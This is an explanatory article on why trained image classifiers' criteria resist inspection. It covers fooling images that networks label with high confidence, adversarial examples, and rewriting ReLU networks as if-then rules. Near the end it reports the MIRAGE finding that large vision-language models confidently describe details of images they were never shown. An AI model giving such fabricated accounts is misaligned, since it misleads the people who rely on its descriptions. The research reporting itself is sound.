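# Why a neural network's learned criteria cannot be read off and checked for errors

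## Written instructions and learned weights

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cheetah", "leopard" or "sofa". Its criterion is whatever property of the picture determines the label. In a conventional program, the criterion is written as instructions, which anyone who doubts an answer can read. Most image classifiers today are neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a procedure called training sets using labelled examples. Networks sort photographs far better than any instructions people have written. But a network's criterion isn't written as instructions, so when a network labelled an image of static "cheetah", nobody could look up the instruction responsible.

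### A classifier written by hand

Suppose a programmer wants to pick out cheetahs and settles on three tests (the 15% is an arbitrary figure):

```
1  if the main object in the picture is tan
2  and dark spots cover more than 15% of it
3  and it has four legs
4  then answer "cheetah"
5  otherwise answer "not a cheetah"
```

Someone runs this on a photograph of a leopard, and it answers "cheetah". The programmer can go through the tests one at a time. The leopard is tan and has four legs, so lines 1 and 3 did what they should. The trouble is in line 2, which counts any dark marking as a spot. Khurshudov (2015), in *Suddenly, a leopard print sofa appears…*, explains how the coats differ: the markings of leopards and jaguars form small groups called rosettes, while a cheetah has only a scatter of plain black spots. So the cure is an edit to line 2:

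```
2  and solid, separate dark spots cover more than 15% of it
```

The program now labels the leopard "not a cheetah". It also rejects a leopard-print sofa, which is tan and four-legged and which the first version would have labelled a cheetah. Anyone can work out two of its remaining errors by reading the text, without running the program on more photographs. Line 3 will reject a cheetah lying in long grass with its legs hidden, and a sofa in cheetah print will pass all three tests.

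The example is simplified, because "It has four legs" is a line of English and someone would still have to write the instructions that find legs in a picture. The computer works with a grid of whole numbers from 0 to 255, with one each for red, green and blue in every pixel. A photograph of 800 by 600 pixels has 1.44 million of these numbers. All of them change when the camera moves, as Stanford's lecture *Image Classification* (2025) points out. In a University of Washington lecture also called *Image Classification*, Krishna (2026) contrasts recognising a cat with sorting a list of numbers, and says that for the cat there is "no obvious way to hard-code the algorithm". Programmers who tried wrote good instructions for finding edges and corners, but it was then unclear what the next instruction should be.

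### A classifier made by training

Training gets round this by starting from a calculation general enough to express a great many criteria. In the simplest version each label has its own weights, one per pixel. The computer multiplies every pixel by its weight, adds up the results, and adds one more number, the bias, which shifts the score up or down whatever the picture. Stanford's toy example is a picture of four pixels with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and the bias is 1.1, so the cat score is

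0.2 × 56 − 0.5 × 231 + 0.1 × 24 + 2.0 × 2 + 1.1 = −96.8

The same sum with other weights gives 437.9 for "dog" and 60.75 for "ship". (The slide shows 61.95 because it leaves out the ship's bias.) The highest score wins, so this picture gets the label "dog".

A neural network stacks many such sums. Each of its elements, called units, takes in some numbers, computes a weighted sum with its own weights and bias, and passes on a result. Many units first apply a rule called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A sum of 437.9 would stay 437.9, and a sum of −96.8 would become 0. The units come in layers. Those in the first layer take in the pixels, those in the next layer take in the first layer's results, and so on until the last layer produces one score per label. Without ReLU or a similar rule, a hundred layers could express nothing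 that one layer couldn't, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

3Blue1Brown's online lesson *But what is a Neural Network?* describes a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. It takes in 784 pixels, has two middle layers of 16 units each, and produces 10 scores, one per digit. Instead of ReLU, its units use an older rule that squeezes each sum into the range from 0 to 1. The network has 13,002 weights and biases in total. Training sets both in the same way, and people usually call both "weights".

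Scores can be any size, positive or negative. A last step, softmax, turns them into shares between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. A label's share is the network's confidence in that label. Kim (2026), in *ML Refresher / Softmax Regression*, a lecture at Berkeley, uses the scores 1, −2 and 3. With three labels attached, the calculation looks like this:

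| Label | Score | e to the power of the score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| leopard | 1 | 2.718 | 0.118 |
| sofa | −2 | 0.135 | 0.006 |
| cheetah | 3 | 20.086 | 0.876 |
| total | | 22.939 | 1 |

The answer is "cheetah", with a confidence of 0.876. This confidence only compares the listed labels with each other, so adding 100 to all three scores would leave every confidence unchanged. Softmax also cannot return "none of these" unless someone has included it as a label.

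### One step of training

A new network has random weights, so its first labels are nonsense. Suppose the picture in the table is really a leopard. The network gave that label a confidence of only 0.118. Training uses a single number, called the loss, to measure how bad that is. The loss is usually minus the natural logarithm of the confidence in the right label, which here is 2.133. It is 0 at full confidence and grows without limit as the confidence approaches zero.

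The logarithmic loss responds to every small change in a weight. Counting mistakes would seem more natural, but Kim explains that the count doesn't move when a weight changes slightly. It changes only when a different label gets the highest score, so it doesn't show which way to adjust the weights.

That response is what gradient descent uses. For each weight, the computer works out the slope, meaning how fast the loss would rise if the weight rose a little, and then moves the weight a small step the other way. For a classifier with one layer, Kim derives a short formula:

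slope = input × (confidence − target)

The target is 1 for the right label and 0 for every other label. Take the weight that links one particular pixel to the leopard score. Say the pixel's brightness, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is 0.5, and the weight is currently 0.2. The slope is 0.5 × (0.118 − 1) = −0.441. It is negative, so raising the weight lowers the loss. How far to move depends on the learning rate, a number that the programmer picks. With a learning rate of 0.1,

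new weight = 0.2 − 0.1 × (−0.441) = 0.2441

This one change raises the leopard score from 1 to 1.022, raises the confidence in "leopard" from 0.118 to 0.121, and lowers the loss from 2.133 to 2.113. In the same step, the weight from that pixel to the cheetah score has a slope of 0.5 × 0.876 = 0.438, so that weight goes down by 0.0438. The step also adjusts every other weight by its own amount.

With several layers, the slopes take more work to compute because a weight in an early layer affects the scores only through the later layers. A method called backpropagation computes them efficiently, and the step stays the same. The computer repeats this step over small batches of pictures until the loss settles. Kim's one-layer classifier trains on 60,000 handwritten digits in a couple of seconds and then gets fewer than 8% of digits wrong.

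A network's final weights depend partly on the random numbers they started from. 3Blue1Brown's *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn* compares training to a ball rolling downhill in a landscape with many valleys, with no guarantee that it ends up in the deepest one. Two programmers who use the same pictures and the same code can therefore end up with different weights.

The step used a pixel's brightness, a confidence, a target and a learning rate. None of these refers to spots or legs, and "leopard" appeared only as a position in a list of labels.

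### What the programmer writes

People choose the architecture, which is the arrangement of units and layers, as well as the loss and the method for reducing it. They also collect the pictures and labels. They can read all of this and correct mistakes in it, such as a batch of leopards labelled "cheetah". But none of it contains the test that separates cheetahs from leopards. As 3Blue1Brown explains for the digit network, people write an algorithm that adjusts 13,002 numbers, but nobody writes one for recognising digits.

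Khurshudov gave a picture of a leopard-print sofa to CaffeNet, a pre-trained image network, and it returned class 290, "jaguar". Unlike the written instructions, the network had no line 2 that he could check for the error. He guessed that it was matching spotty texture and ignoring the shape of the body. This is plausible, since texture separates the big cats well and spotted sofas are rare in the training photographs, but he was inferring the criterion from the network's behaviour. He doubted that the obvious remedy, adding sofas to the training pictures, would help much, because there will always be some other object in an unexpected pattern. Adding pictures is also much less direct than editing a line, because it changes the examples, and training then changes the weights in whatever way reduces the loss.

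Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, named this contrast in his 2017 essay "Software 2.0". In Software 1.0, people write source code and a compiler turns it into a program. In Software 2.0, the source code is the dataset together with the architecture, and training "compiles the dataset into the binary" (quoted on Simon Willison's blog). The analogy describes the division of labour well and explains why so much of the work is now collecting and cleaning labelled data. But it can mislead because, unlike ordinary source code, a dataset doesn't contain the criterion that the finished program will apply. It contains only cases that the criterion has to get right, and many different criteria get the same cases right.

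In his June 2025 talk *Software Is Changing (Again)*, Karpathy recalls that as Autopilot's networks grew, his team deleted much of the hand-written code that had done the same work. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, Karpathy (2026) adds Software 3.0, in which people steer a language model with written prompts. He also says that traditional software automates what people can specify, while trained models automate what people can verify. "Verify" here means scoring the answers, which doesn't require knowing how the network arrived at them.

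### Three claims about the criterion

Discussions of neural networks often run together three claims:

- Nobody has stated the criterion anywhere.
- Nobody can work the criterion out from the weights.
- Nobody can find the criterion's failures by inspection.

The account of training above supports the claim that the criterion is unstated, but by itself it doesn't support the other two claims. In one sense the weights contain the whole criterion, since they determine the label for every possible picture, and anyone with a computer can calculate that label. But the weights don't include a shorter statement of the criterion, in terms such as spots and legs, that a person could compare with what they wanted. Whether people can recover such a statement depends on the network and on the tools they have.

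The learned criteria of a one-layer classifier can be easy to read and check. Each label has one weight per pixel, so a person can view the weights as a picture. Krishna calls the weights for "cat" a "cat template". Stanford's toy classifier is small enough to read directly. Its weights for "dog" are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0. None is negative, so brightening a pixel never lowers the dog score and usually raises it a lot. This suggests that the classifier will label a plain white square "dog", and it does. With all four pixels at 255, the scores are 1,252.7 for "dog", 460.1 for "cat" and 37.05 for "ship". Nobody wrote the rule "bright things are dogs", but a person can find it in the weights within a few minutes, along with a picture on which it fails. The weights in this example are only illustrative, but weights from training could be read the same way.

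Learned criteria are much harder to read from the weights when a network has a few more layers. 3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network* returns to the digit network after training, when it labels about 96% of new digits correctly. The hope was that the first middle layer would pick out small edges and the second would pick out loops and lines. But the weights into the first middle layer look "almost random" when drawn as pictures, with some loose blobs. The network also confidently labels random noise as a 5.

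Assessments of large networks were even more pessimistic. *Demystifying the Black Box That Is AI*, a 2017 Scientific American article, says that a programmer who reviewed every parameter of AlphaGo, the system that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, would not learn much from them, because their meaning is spread over billions of connections. In the same article, the computer scientist Alan Fern says that an honest explanation would trace the firing of every node, and that no human could interpret the result. This seems a fair report of what people could do with the parameters in 2017, but the limit doesn't follow from the way training works, and better tools could remove it.

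People can find a network's failures without reading its weights. Khurshudov could not read CaffeNet's weights, but he found a failure with one picture of a sofa. Reading a stated criterion also doesn't guarantee finding its errors, since programmers have overlooked faults in ordinary code that was in front of them. A failure is a mismatch between the criterion and what people wanted, so even someone who could read every weight would still need somebody to say what should count as a cheetah.

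## The experiment in which static was labelled a cheetah

The "cheetah" static came out of a search for images that a trained network would label with high confidence. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) explain that they had hoped for pictures that people would recognise too, and hadn't set out to trick the network. They mostly got static and abstract patterns, which they called fooling images because the network labelled them with near-certainty while people could see no object in them. Khurshudov could guess what the network had matched on his sofa because the sofa had spots, but static gives a person far fewer clues.

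### The networks

The experiment mainly used AlexNet, in a trained copy that comes with the software package Caffe. (Khurshudov's CaffeNet is a slight variant.) It had learned from 1.3 million photographs in ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 labels. Its top label was wrong for 42.6% of test photographs, which was close to the state of the art. Random guessing would be wrong 99.9% of the time. The experiment also used LeNet, a smaller network that reads handwritten digits. It learned from 60,000 digits in the MNIST dataset and gets 0.94% of test digits wrong.

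The network was already trained when the experiment began, and its weights stayed fixed during the search. For most of the work, Nguyen and colleagues only gave it images and read its confidence scores.

### The search

They used an evolutionary algorithm, a method that makes random changes to candidates and keeps the ones that score best. Their version, MAP-Elites, works on all 1,000 labels at once by storing the best image so far for each label:

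1. Make a set of random images, run them through the network, and store the highest scorer for each label.
2. Pick a stored image at random and make a copy with random changes.
3. Run the copy through the network to get its confidence for every label.
4. Wherever the copy beats the stored image for a label, store the copy instead.
5. Go back to step 2.

Suppose the best "cheetah" so far scores 3%, and a changed copy of the best "robin" scores 4% for cheetah. The copy becomes the new best "cheetah", whatever it looks like. Images could move between labels in this way, and closely related labels often ended up with similar images. One type of image scored highly for three kinds of lizard.

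The search never reads a weight, and nobody told it what a cheetah looks like. It simply keeps whatever raises the confidence.

AlexNet's score for each image was an average over ten versions of it: crops from the centre and four corners, and their mirror images. To average 99%, every version must score at least 90%, so the high-scoring images didn't depend on every pixel being in an exact position.

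### Two ways to encode an image

The search can only make random changes to something, and Nguyen and colleagues tried two kinds of description for it to change.

In the direct encoding, an image's description is its list of pixels. An image for AlexNet has 256 × 256 pixels with three numbers each (hue, saturation and brightness), or 196,608 numbers. Every number starts at a random value between 0 and 255, so the first images are static. Each number has a 10% chance of changing whenever the search copies the image, and this chance halves every 1,000 generations. Neighbouring pixels change independently, so the images keep looking like static however long the search runs.

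In the indirect encoding, the description is a small network that draws the picture, called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN). The computer runs it once for every pixel, putting in the pixel's x and y position and getting back a colour. The network's units can apply functions such as a sine wave or a bell curve. A bell curve is symmetric about its peak, so putting x through one makes the left half of the picture mirror the right. Putting y through a sine wave gives bands that repeat from top to bottom. The search changes the network's weights, functions and connections, and one small change can alter the entire picture.

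CPPNs can draw things that people recognise. Visitors to a website called PicBreeder had bred such images by picking the ones they liked, and had named the objects that emerged. When Nguyen and colleagues ran some of these images through AlexNet, its top label was often related to the visitor's name for the object. So the encoding could produce recognisable pictures, and the network could recognise them. But when the search selected images by the network's confidence instead of people's preferences, it usually produced pictures that people wouldn't recognise.

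### Static images

Within 50 generations, every run had produced, for each of the ten digits, static that LeNet labelled as that digit with 99.99% confidence. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that LeNet was easy to fool because its training set was small, so they tested AlexNet next.

AlexNet was much harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the 1,000 labels was 21.59%. Images reached 99% confidence for only 45 labels.

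"Cheetah" was one of the exceptions. The paper's opening figure shows static images above and patterned images below, all labelled with at least 99.6% confidence, and the cheetah is among the static. Slate's *State-of-the-Art Artificial Intelligence Can’t Tell What’s in These Simple Pictures* (2015), reprinted from Wired, also lists cheetahs with the static, alongside centipedes and peacocks. The image looks like a television with no signal, not like the spots a person would include in a written test for cheetahs.

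The search began with pure static and needed thousands of generations to improve on it, so not just any static would have worked. Two descriptions can give the opposite impression. Nguyen and colleagues write in their abstract of a network being certain "that white noise static is a lion", and Slate describes "images of pure static". The search replaced a stored image only with one that scored higher, so the best random static in the first generation can't have scored above the final image for the same label. For a typical label, that means random static scored 21.59% at most. The finished images also aren't quite featureless. Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, note that a very close look often reveals a small "object" near the centre, and their volunteers matched such images to the labels more often than chance.

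Small networks can be fooled with less searching. 3Blue1Brown's digit network labelled random noise a 5 without any search. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) needed only one step on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures with ten labels. They started with random noise, computed how changing each pixel would affect the network's confidence in a chosen label, and changed all the pixels slightly to raise that confidence. This produced the chosen label 75.3% of the time on average. It always worked for frogs and trucks, and worked 24.7% of the time for airplanes.

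Nguyen and colleagues also used slopes in this way, as an alternative to evolution. With the weights held fixed, backpropagation can also compute how a confidence changes with each pixel. They started from the average ImageNet picture plus a little noise and followed the slope until AlexNet's confidence reached 99.99%. The results were again mostly unrecognisable. When they added rules that limited large pixel values and blurred fine detail, more recognisable shapes appeared, but confidence was slightly lower.

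### Patterned images

The drawing networks worked far better than changing pixels directly. After only 5,000 generations, their images reached a median confidence of 88.11%, and most labels had a high-scoring image.

AlexNet's median confidence was no higher on real photographs than on the patterned fooling images. On the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, it was 60.3% overall and 86.7% where the top label was correct. The simplest defence, ignoring answers below some level of confidence, therefore fails. A cut-off at 87% would discard more than half of the correctly labelled photographs and still accept more than half of the patterned fooling images.

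A person who knows the label of a patterned image can often see which features led the network to choose it. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, the "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. The "school bus" in Slate's article consists of yellow and black stripes. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the search only has to produce features that distinguish a label from the other 999, not the rest of the object. If stripes are enough to distinguish a school bus, the image doesn't need wheels or windows.

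Many of these images repeat one element. When Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the copies by hand, the network's confidence in many cases fell slightly, so the extra copies had been raising it. A person would think endless buttons made something a worse example of a remote control. The researchers concluded that networks tend to learn parts and textures more than the overall structure of objects. Their conclusion agrees with Khurshudov's guess about the sofa and, like his guess, comes from changing the input and watching the output.

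Dogs and cats were the hardest labels to fake. This may be because ImageNet has many dog and cat pictures, so the network learned them more thoroughly. Another possible reason is softmax, which makes the confidences for all labels add up to 1. ImageNet has separate labels for similar breeds, such as the Japanese spaniel and the Blenheim spaniel, and an image that raises the score of one will usually raise the score of the other, which makes it difficult for either to get near 99%. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

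### Whether the images fool other networks

If each network had picked up its own private quirks, an image bred on one network should mean nothing to another. Nguyen and colleagues trained pairs of networks that had the same architecture and the same training pictures and differed only in their random starting weights. They bred patterned images on each network and then showed them to its partner. *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* gives these averages:

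| | ImageNet pair | MNIST pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both networks chose the same label | 64.4% | 46.0% |
| Same label, and both at least 99% confident | 6.1% | 27.3% |
| Where the labels matched, the network that bred the image was more confident | 96.6% | 92.2% |

Agreement of 64.4% is high when there are 1,000 possible labels. Networks with very different weights had evidently learned overlapping criteria. But the other network was nearly always less confident, so part of each image's score depended on details of the particular network it was evolved on. Agreement was lower between architectures. AlexNet gave the same label to 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet, a more accurate network, and GoogLeNet gave the same label to 17.3% of AlexNet's. All of these tests used patterned images, so they don't show whether another network would also have labelled the static a cheetah.

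Combining several networks did not help much either. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the confidences of CaffeNet, AlexNet and GoogLeNet and ran the search against the average. After 4,000 generations, the search had found images with an average confidence above 90% for 231 of the 1,000 labels, and the median confidence was 65.2%.

### Retraining with fooling images as an extra label

An obvious remedy is to include fooling images in the training data. Nguyen and colleagues gave patterned images that had fooled the network a new label, for fooling images, and trained a new network on the enlarged set. Then they ran the search again on the new network.

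Training on fooling images did not stop the search from finding new ones on MNIST. The first batch contained 6,000 fooling images, and each later round added another 1,000. The experiment went through 15 networks, counting the original. By the end, fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set, and the search still found new ones with a median confidence of 99.15%. The median had dipped to 72.52% for the fourth network and 76.13% for the seventh, but it recovered each time.

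Retraining on fooling images worked much better on ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 fooling images, about seven times as many as an ordinary label has, and trained a new AlexNet for ten days. The median confidence that the search could reach fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. Both networks had the same error on ordinary photographs, 42.6%. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the remedy worked here because CPPN images are easier to tell from photographs than from handwritten digits.

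Nguyen and colleagues wanted the new label to mark unrecognisable images. Despite the large drop on ImageNet, the network had learned something closer to a label for images drawn by a CPPN. When they gave it 70 PicBreeder images that people do recognise, it put 45 of them under the new label. In the training set, the two labels would have applied to the same images.

This remedy, like the extra sofa pictures that Khurshudov considered, adds examples without editing any criterion. The new network rejected most fooling images of the old type, but nobody had written down what it was rejecting, so only further experiments could show where the new boundary was. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had the same difficulty with noise. They trained a network until it made no errors on random noise, but noise that had been through a single step of improvement still fooled it.

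### The 2025 replication

AlexNet is an old network, and better ones might not have the same problem. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated both searches on AlexNet and two later designs. ResNet-50 is a 50-layer network of the same broad family as AlexNet. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and processes them together. The researchers also ran longer searches with larger populations, and added a new search, also called SPOOF.

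SPOOF is much simpler than MAP-Elites. It starts from a black image. On each try, it picks one pixel and one of the three colour channels at random, gives that channel a random value, and measures the network's confidence in the chosen label. It keeps the change if the confidence has gone up and undoes it otherwise. It makes a separate image for each label, using 50,000 tries per image.

The table gives the median confidence over the 1,000 ImageNet labels, in per cent:

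| Search | Tries per label | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, 2014 settings | 8,000 | 25.89 | 28.67 | 95.08 |
| Static, longer search | 50,000 | 99.91 | 79.51 | 99.49 |
| Patterns, 2014 settings | 2,000 | 90.81 | 51.62 | 79.48 |
| Patterns, longer search | 50,000 | 99.15 | 81.82 | 92.41 |
| SPOOF | 50,000 | 96.85 | 98.02 | 99.61 |

With the 2014 settings, the AlexNet figures come close to the originals of 21.59% and 88.11%, so the old result holds up. But with about six times as many tries, static reached a median of 99.91% on AlexNet, so the low median in 2014 was due more to the search than to the network. The original settings are consistent with this. If the chance of changing a number halves every 1,000 generations, then by generation 15,000 the average copy differs from its parent in fewer than one of its 196,608 numbers, and the search has almost stopped.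 Random static still doesn't fool the network, but static that does seems to exist for nearly every label, and a long enough search can find it.

ViT-B/16, the newest of the three designs, was also the easiest to fool with static. It reached 95.08% with the 2014 settings, while the other two stayed below 30%. Gupta and colleagues describe it as arguably the current state of the art, which is generous for a design from 2020. Still, it is far more recent than AlexNet, and its training had not removed the weakness. ResNet-50 resisted the two older searches best, but SPOOF fooled it.

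SPOOF's images are nearly black. The search changed 2.35% of the pixels for AlexNet, 1.25% for ResNet-50 and 3.62% for ViT-B/16. In a 224 × 224 image, 1.25% is about 630 scattered pixels. Some failures are not apparent from the medians. AlexNet's mean confidence in SPOOF's images was only 75.42%, and SPOOF failed to fool it for about one label in nine. Gupta and colleagues tried other starting images. Starting from white slowed the search a little, and random static was the worst start of the three.

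They then tested the retraining remedy. Each network got a 1,001st label with 10,000 of its own fooling images to learn from. The table compares the median confidence before and after, in per cent:

| Search | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, 2014 settings | 90.81 → 83.97 | 51.62 → 60.05 | 79.48 → 75.42 |
| Static, longer search | 99.91 → 99.72 | 79.51 → 2.60 | 99.49 → 99.95 |
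| SPOOF | 96.85 → 97.24 | 98.02 → 99.72 | 99.61 → 99.99 |

Retraining gave a real defence in only one of the nine combinations, ResNet-50 against static. Gupta and colleagues conclude that retraining offers little protection, but their evidence is weaker than it looks for two reasons. First, they retrained only the last layer and froze all the weights before it, so the network could recombine what it already computed but couldn't learn to compute anything new. Nguyen and colleagues had trained the whole network afresh, which may be why their median for patterned images on AlexNet fell to 11.7%, while Gupta and colleagues' fell only to 83.97%. Second, SPOOF got 150,000 tries against the retrained networks, three times as many as before. The results suggest that retraining only the last layer mostly fails. It is still unknown whether full retraining would protect a vision transformer.

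*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reached unrecognisable images from the opposite direction, by starting with real pictures and altering them heavily while keeping the network's label the same. At the strongest setting, ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, still labelled every picture correctly. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, served as a stand-in for human viewers. Its accuracy on the altered ImageNet pictures fell to 33%, where guessing would give 10%. Random noise of equal strength left CLIP at 61%, so the alterations had removed more of the recognisable content than noise would.

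### Noise and vision-language models

None of these classifiers could have answered "static", because static isn't on their list of labels. That doesn't justify the 99.6% confidence, since a network that couldn't classify the image could have given every label 0.1%. A vision-language model, which takes a picture and a question and replies in words, has no such list and can answer "noise". Nobody appears to have published the results in 2026 of showing current models static, plain or optimised, and asking what it is. Similar tests have had mixed results.

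In one example, *What do your logits know?* (2026) adds increasing amounts of random noise to a computer-drawn scene and asks models at each level whether the image contains a grey sphere. Qwen3-VL-8B switched from "Yes" to "No" at fairly low levels of noise, while Llama-3.2-11B kept answering "Yes" up to the highest level. The example uses only one image, and a "No" might be a default answer to noisy images rather than a sign that the model detected the noise.

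*Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) tested models that chose control actions from camera frames by replacing the frames with noise. Qwen2.5-VL-72B made the same choice as before in 39.6% of cases. Its score was the same with a blank frame and with no frame, which suggests that it falls back on a default answer. MiniCPM-V 4.5 and Kimi K2.6 never repeated their original choice on noise. They were reacting to the loss of the picture in some way, but a changed choice does not show that they recognised the noise as static.

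Noise can also reveal structure in a network trained without labels. In *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (2026), researchers fed white noise to eight vision transformers of the DINO family. Although the pixels were independent of one another, the models' internal responses formed coherent patterns across the image. The patterns must have come from the models, since the input had none. The researchers compare this to pareidolia, the human habit of seeing faces in clouds and wood grain.

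Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026), in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, removed even the noise by reducing patches of photographs to one average colour each. They had small vision-language models sort the patches into "human", "animal", "cartoon", "alien" or "other". When the question described the categories as kinds of face, Qwen2-VL-2B answered "human" for all 400 patches, while LLaVA-1.5 and SmolVLM never did. Qwen2-VL-2B also reported a person in 20 out of 20 such patches when asked simply to describe them. Its rate of "human" answers fell from 100% to zero when the question gave only the category names, and LLaVA-1.5's rose from zero to 100% when the wording suggested there might be a face-like pattern. An answer of "human" from one of these models can therefore depend more on the question than on the picture.

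Larger models have a similar weakness when there is no picture at all. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 by asking them about images that had been deliberately left out. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions that evaluators commonly use, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. The result doesn't predict how these models would label static, since they weren't shown any, but it does mean that a fluent description from such a model is poor evidence that the thing described was in the picture.

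## Writing a network's criterion out as rules

People can write out the criterion a network learned in training, even though nobody stated it beforehand. For a network of ReLU units, they can write it exactly as a list of if-then rules that gives every possible input the same label as the network. The list for a very small network is short enough for anyone to check, but the list for a network like AlexNet would be too long for anyone to ever print, and its rules would refer only to pixel values.

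### A network with two hidden units

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, which could be the brightness of two pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. Between the inputs and the score it has two hidden units, h1 and h2:

```
h1 = max(0, x1 + x2 - 1)
h2 = max(0, x1 - x2)
score = h1 - 2·h2
```

The network answers "yes" if the score is positive and "no" otherwise. The max(0, …) is ReLU. A unit is on if its sum is positive and off otherwise. So once someone knows which units are on, the max disappears and the score is an ordinary weighted sum. Two units can be on or off in four ways, and each gives a rule:

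| h1 | h2 | When this happens | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 ≤ x2 | 0 | no |
| on | off | x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 ≤ x2 | x1 + x2 − 1 | yes |
| off | on | x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 > x2 | −2·x1 + 2·x2 | no |
| on | on | x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 > x2 | −x1 + 3·x2 − 1 | yes if 3·x2 > x1 + 1, otherwise no |

For example, the pair (0.9, 0.8) turns both units on. The last rule gives −0.9 + 2.4 − 1 = 0.5, so the answer is "yes". Computing the units first gives h1 = 0.7 and h2 = 0.1, which give the same score, 0.7 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.5.

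The four rules shrink to one. Every "yes" needs x1 + x2 > 1. If x1 ≤ x2 as well, then 3·x2 is at least x1 + 2·x2, which is more than x1 + 1, so the test in the last row holds there too. The whole network therefore comes down to this:

```
if x1 + x2 > 1 and 3·x2 > x1 + 1, answer "yes"
otherwise answer "no"
```

This is as easy to check as the hand-written cheetah program. If the programmer wanted a "yes" whenever the two pixels were bright on average, regardless of which was brighter, they would look for a fault in the second test, because it treats the pixels differently. The pair (0.1, 1) gets a "yes" and the pair (1, 0.1) gets a "no", even though their average brightness is the same.

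### The general formula

The same method works for a ReLU network of any size. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, set out the general form. A linear region is a set of inputs on which the same units are on. Inside one, the scores are

f(x) = Vx + a

Here x is the list of input numbers, V is a table of weights with one row per label, and a holds one extra number per label. V is the product of the weights of successive layers, with a zero wherever a unit is off. When both units in the two-unit network are on, h1 contributes the weights (1, 1) and h2 contributes (1, −1) times −2. Their sum is V = (−1, 3), with a = −1, as in the last row of the table.

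Each hidden unit also supplies one inequality, which holds either when the unit is on or when it is off. Even in late layers, these inequalities are about the pixels, because inside a region the results a unit receives from other units are weighted sums of the pixels. A complete rule for an image classifier then has the form "if all of these inequalities hold, compute Vx + a and choose the label with the highest score."

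Inside one region, a deep network acts like a one-layer classifier. Anyone can compute V for a photograph and view its "cheetah" row as a picture, much as Krishna's lecture does with the "cat template". But Aytekin (2022) notes in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* that these pictures are often too noisy to interpret. The template also stops applying when a change to the photograph switches a unit on or off.

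### The number of rules

A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N on/off patterns. 3Blue1Brown's digit network has 32 hidden units, so a ReLU version of it could have about 4.3 billion patterns. AlexNet has about 650,000 units, according to Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. The number 2^650,000 has 195,670 digits, and each rule would need roughly 650,000 inequalities. (AlexNet also has a normalisation step that no linear formula reproduces exactly, so strictly the list would only fit a version without that step.)

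Some patterns can never occur. If the small network had a third unit with the sum x1 + x2 − 2, that unit could not be on while h1 was off. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, give bounds that allow for this. The largest number of regions for a single layer of n units with d inputs is

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k units out of n. Two units and two inputs give 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. A hundred units and two inputs give only 5,051, a tiny fraction of 2^100.

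The count can be much higher in a deeper network. If the same hundred units form ten layers of ten, the lower bound from Montúfar and colleagues implies that some choice of weights gives at least 213 trillion regions. They explain this by comparing each layer to a fold. A layer can map several separate parts of the input space onto the same results, so whatever the next layer does to those results happens in all of those parts at once. Similarly, folding a sheet of paper several times and cutting it once makes many cuts.

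With images, even one layer can produce enough patterns to be a problem. The formula for a layer of n units gives all 2^n patterns when there are at least as many inputs as units. The digit network's first middle layer has 16 units and takes 784 pixels as input, so all 65,536 patterns are possible for suitable weights.

These are maximums. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) reports, from proofs and experiments, that the number of patterns is typically far smaller, before and throughout training. But a list far shorter than 2^650,000 rules can still be much too long to read. It is also hard to find out how long a particular network's list would be. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that counting the regions is intractable in general, even with one hidden layer.

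### The rules as a decision tree

Aytekin arranges the rules as a decision tree, in which each answer to a yes-or-no question leads to another question or to a result. For the two-unit network, the first question is whether x1 + x2 > 1 and the second is whether x1 > x2. Each of the tree's four end points holds one of the score formulas. In a deeper network, the earlier answers determine which weighted sum the next question uses. The tree has one level for each hidden unit. A first layer of 64 units already produces 2^64 branches, which Aytekin calls intractable.

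*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves the equivalence for ReLU networks. Aytekin extends it to any activation rule, but the tree becomes infinitely wide if the rule is smooth, as it is in the digit network.

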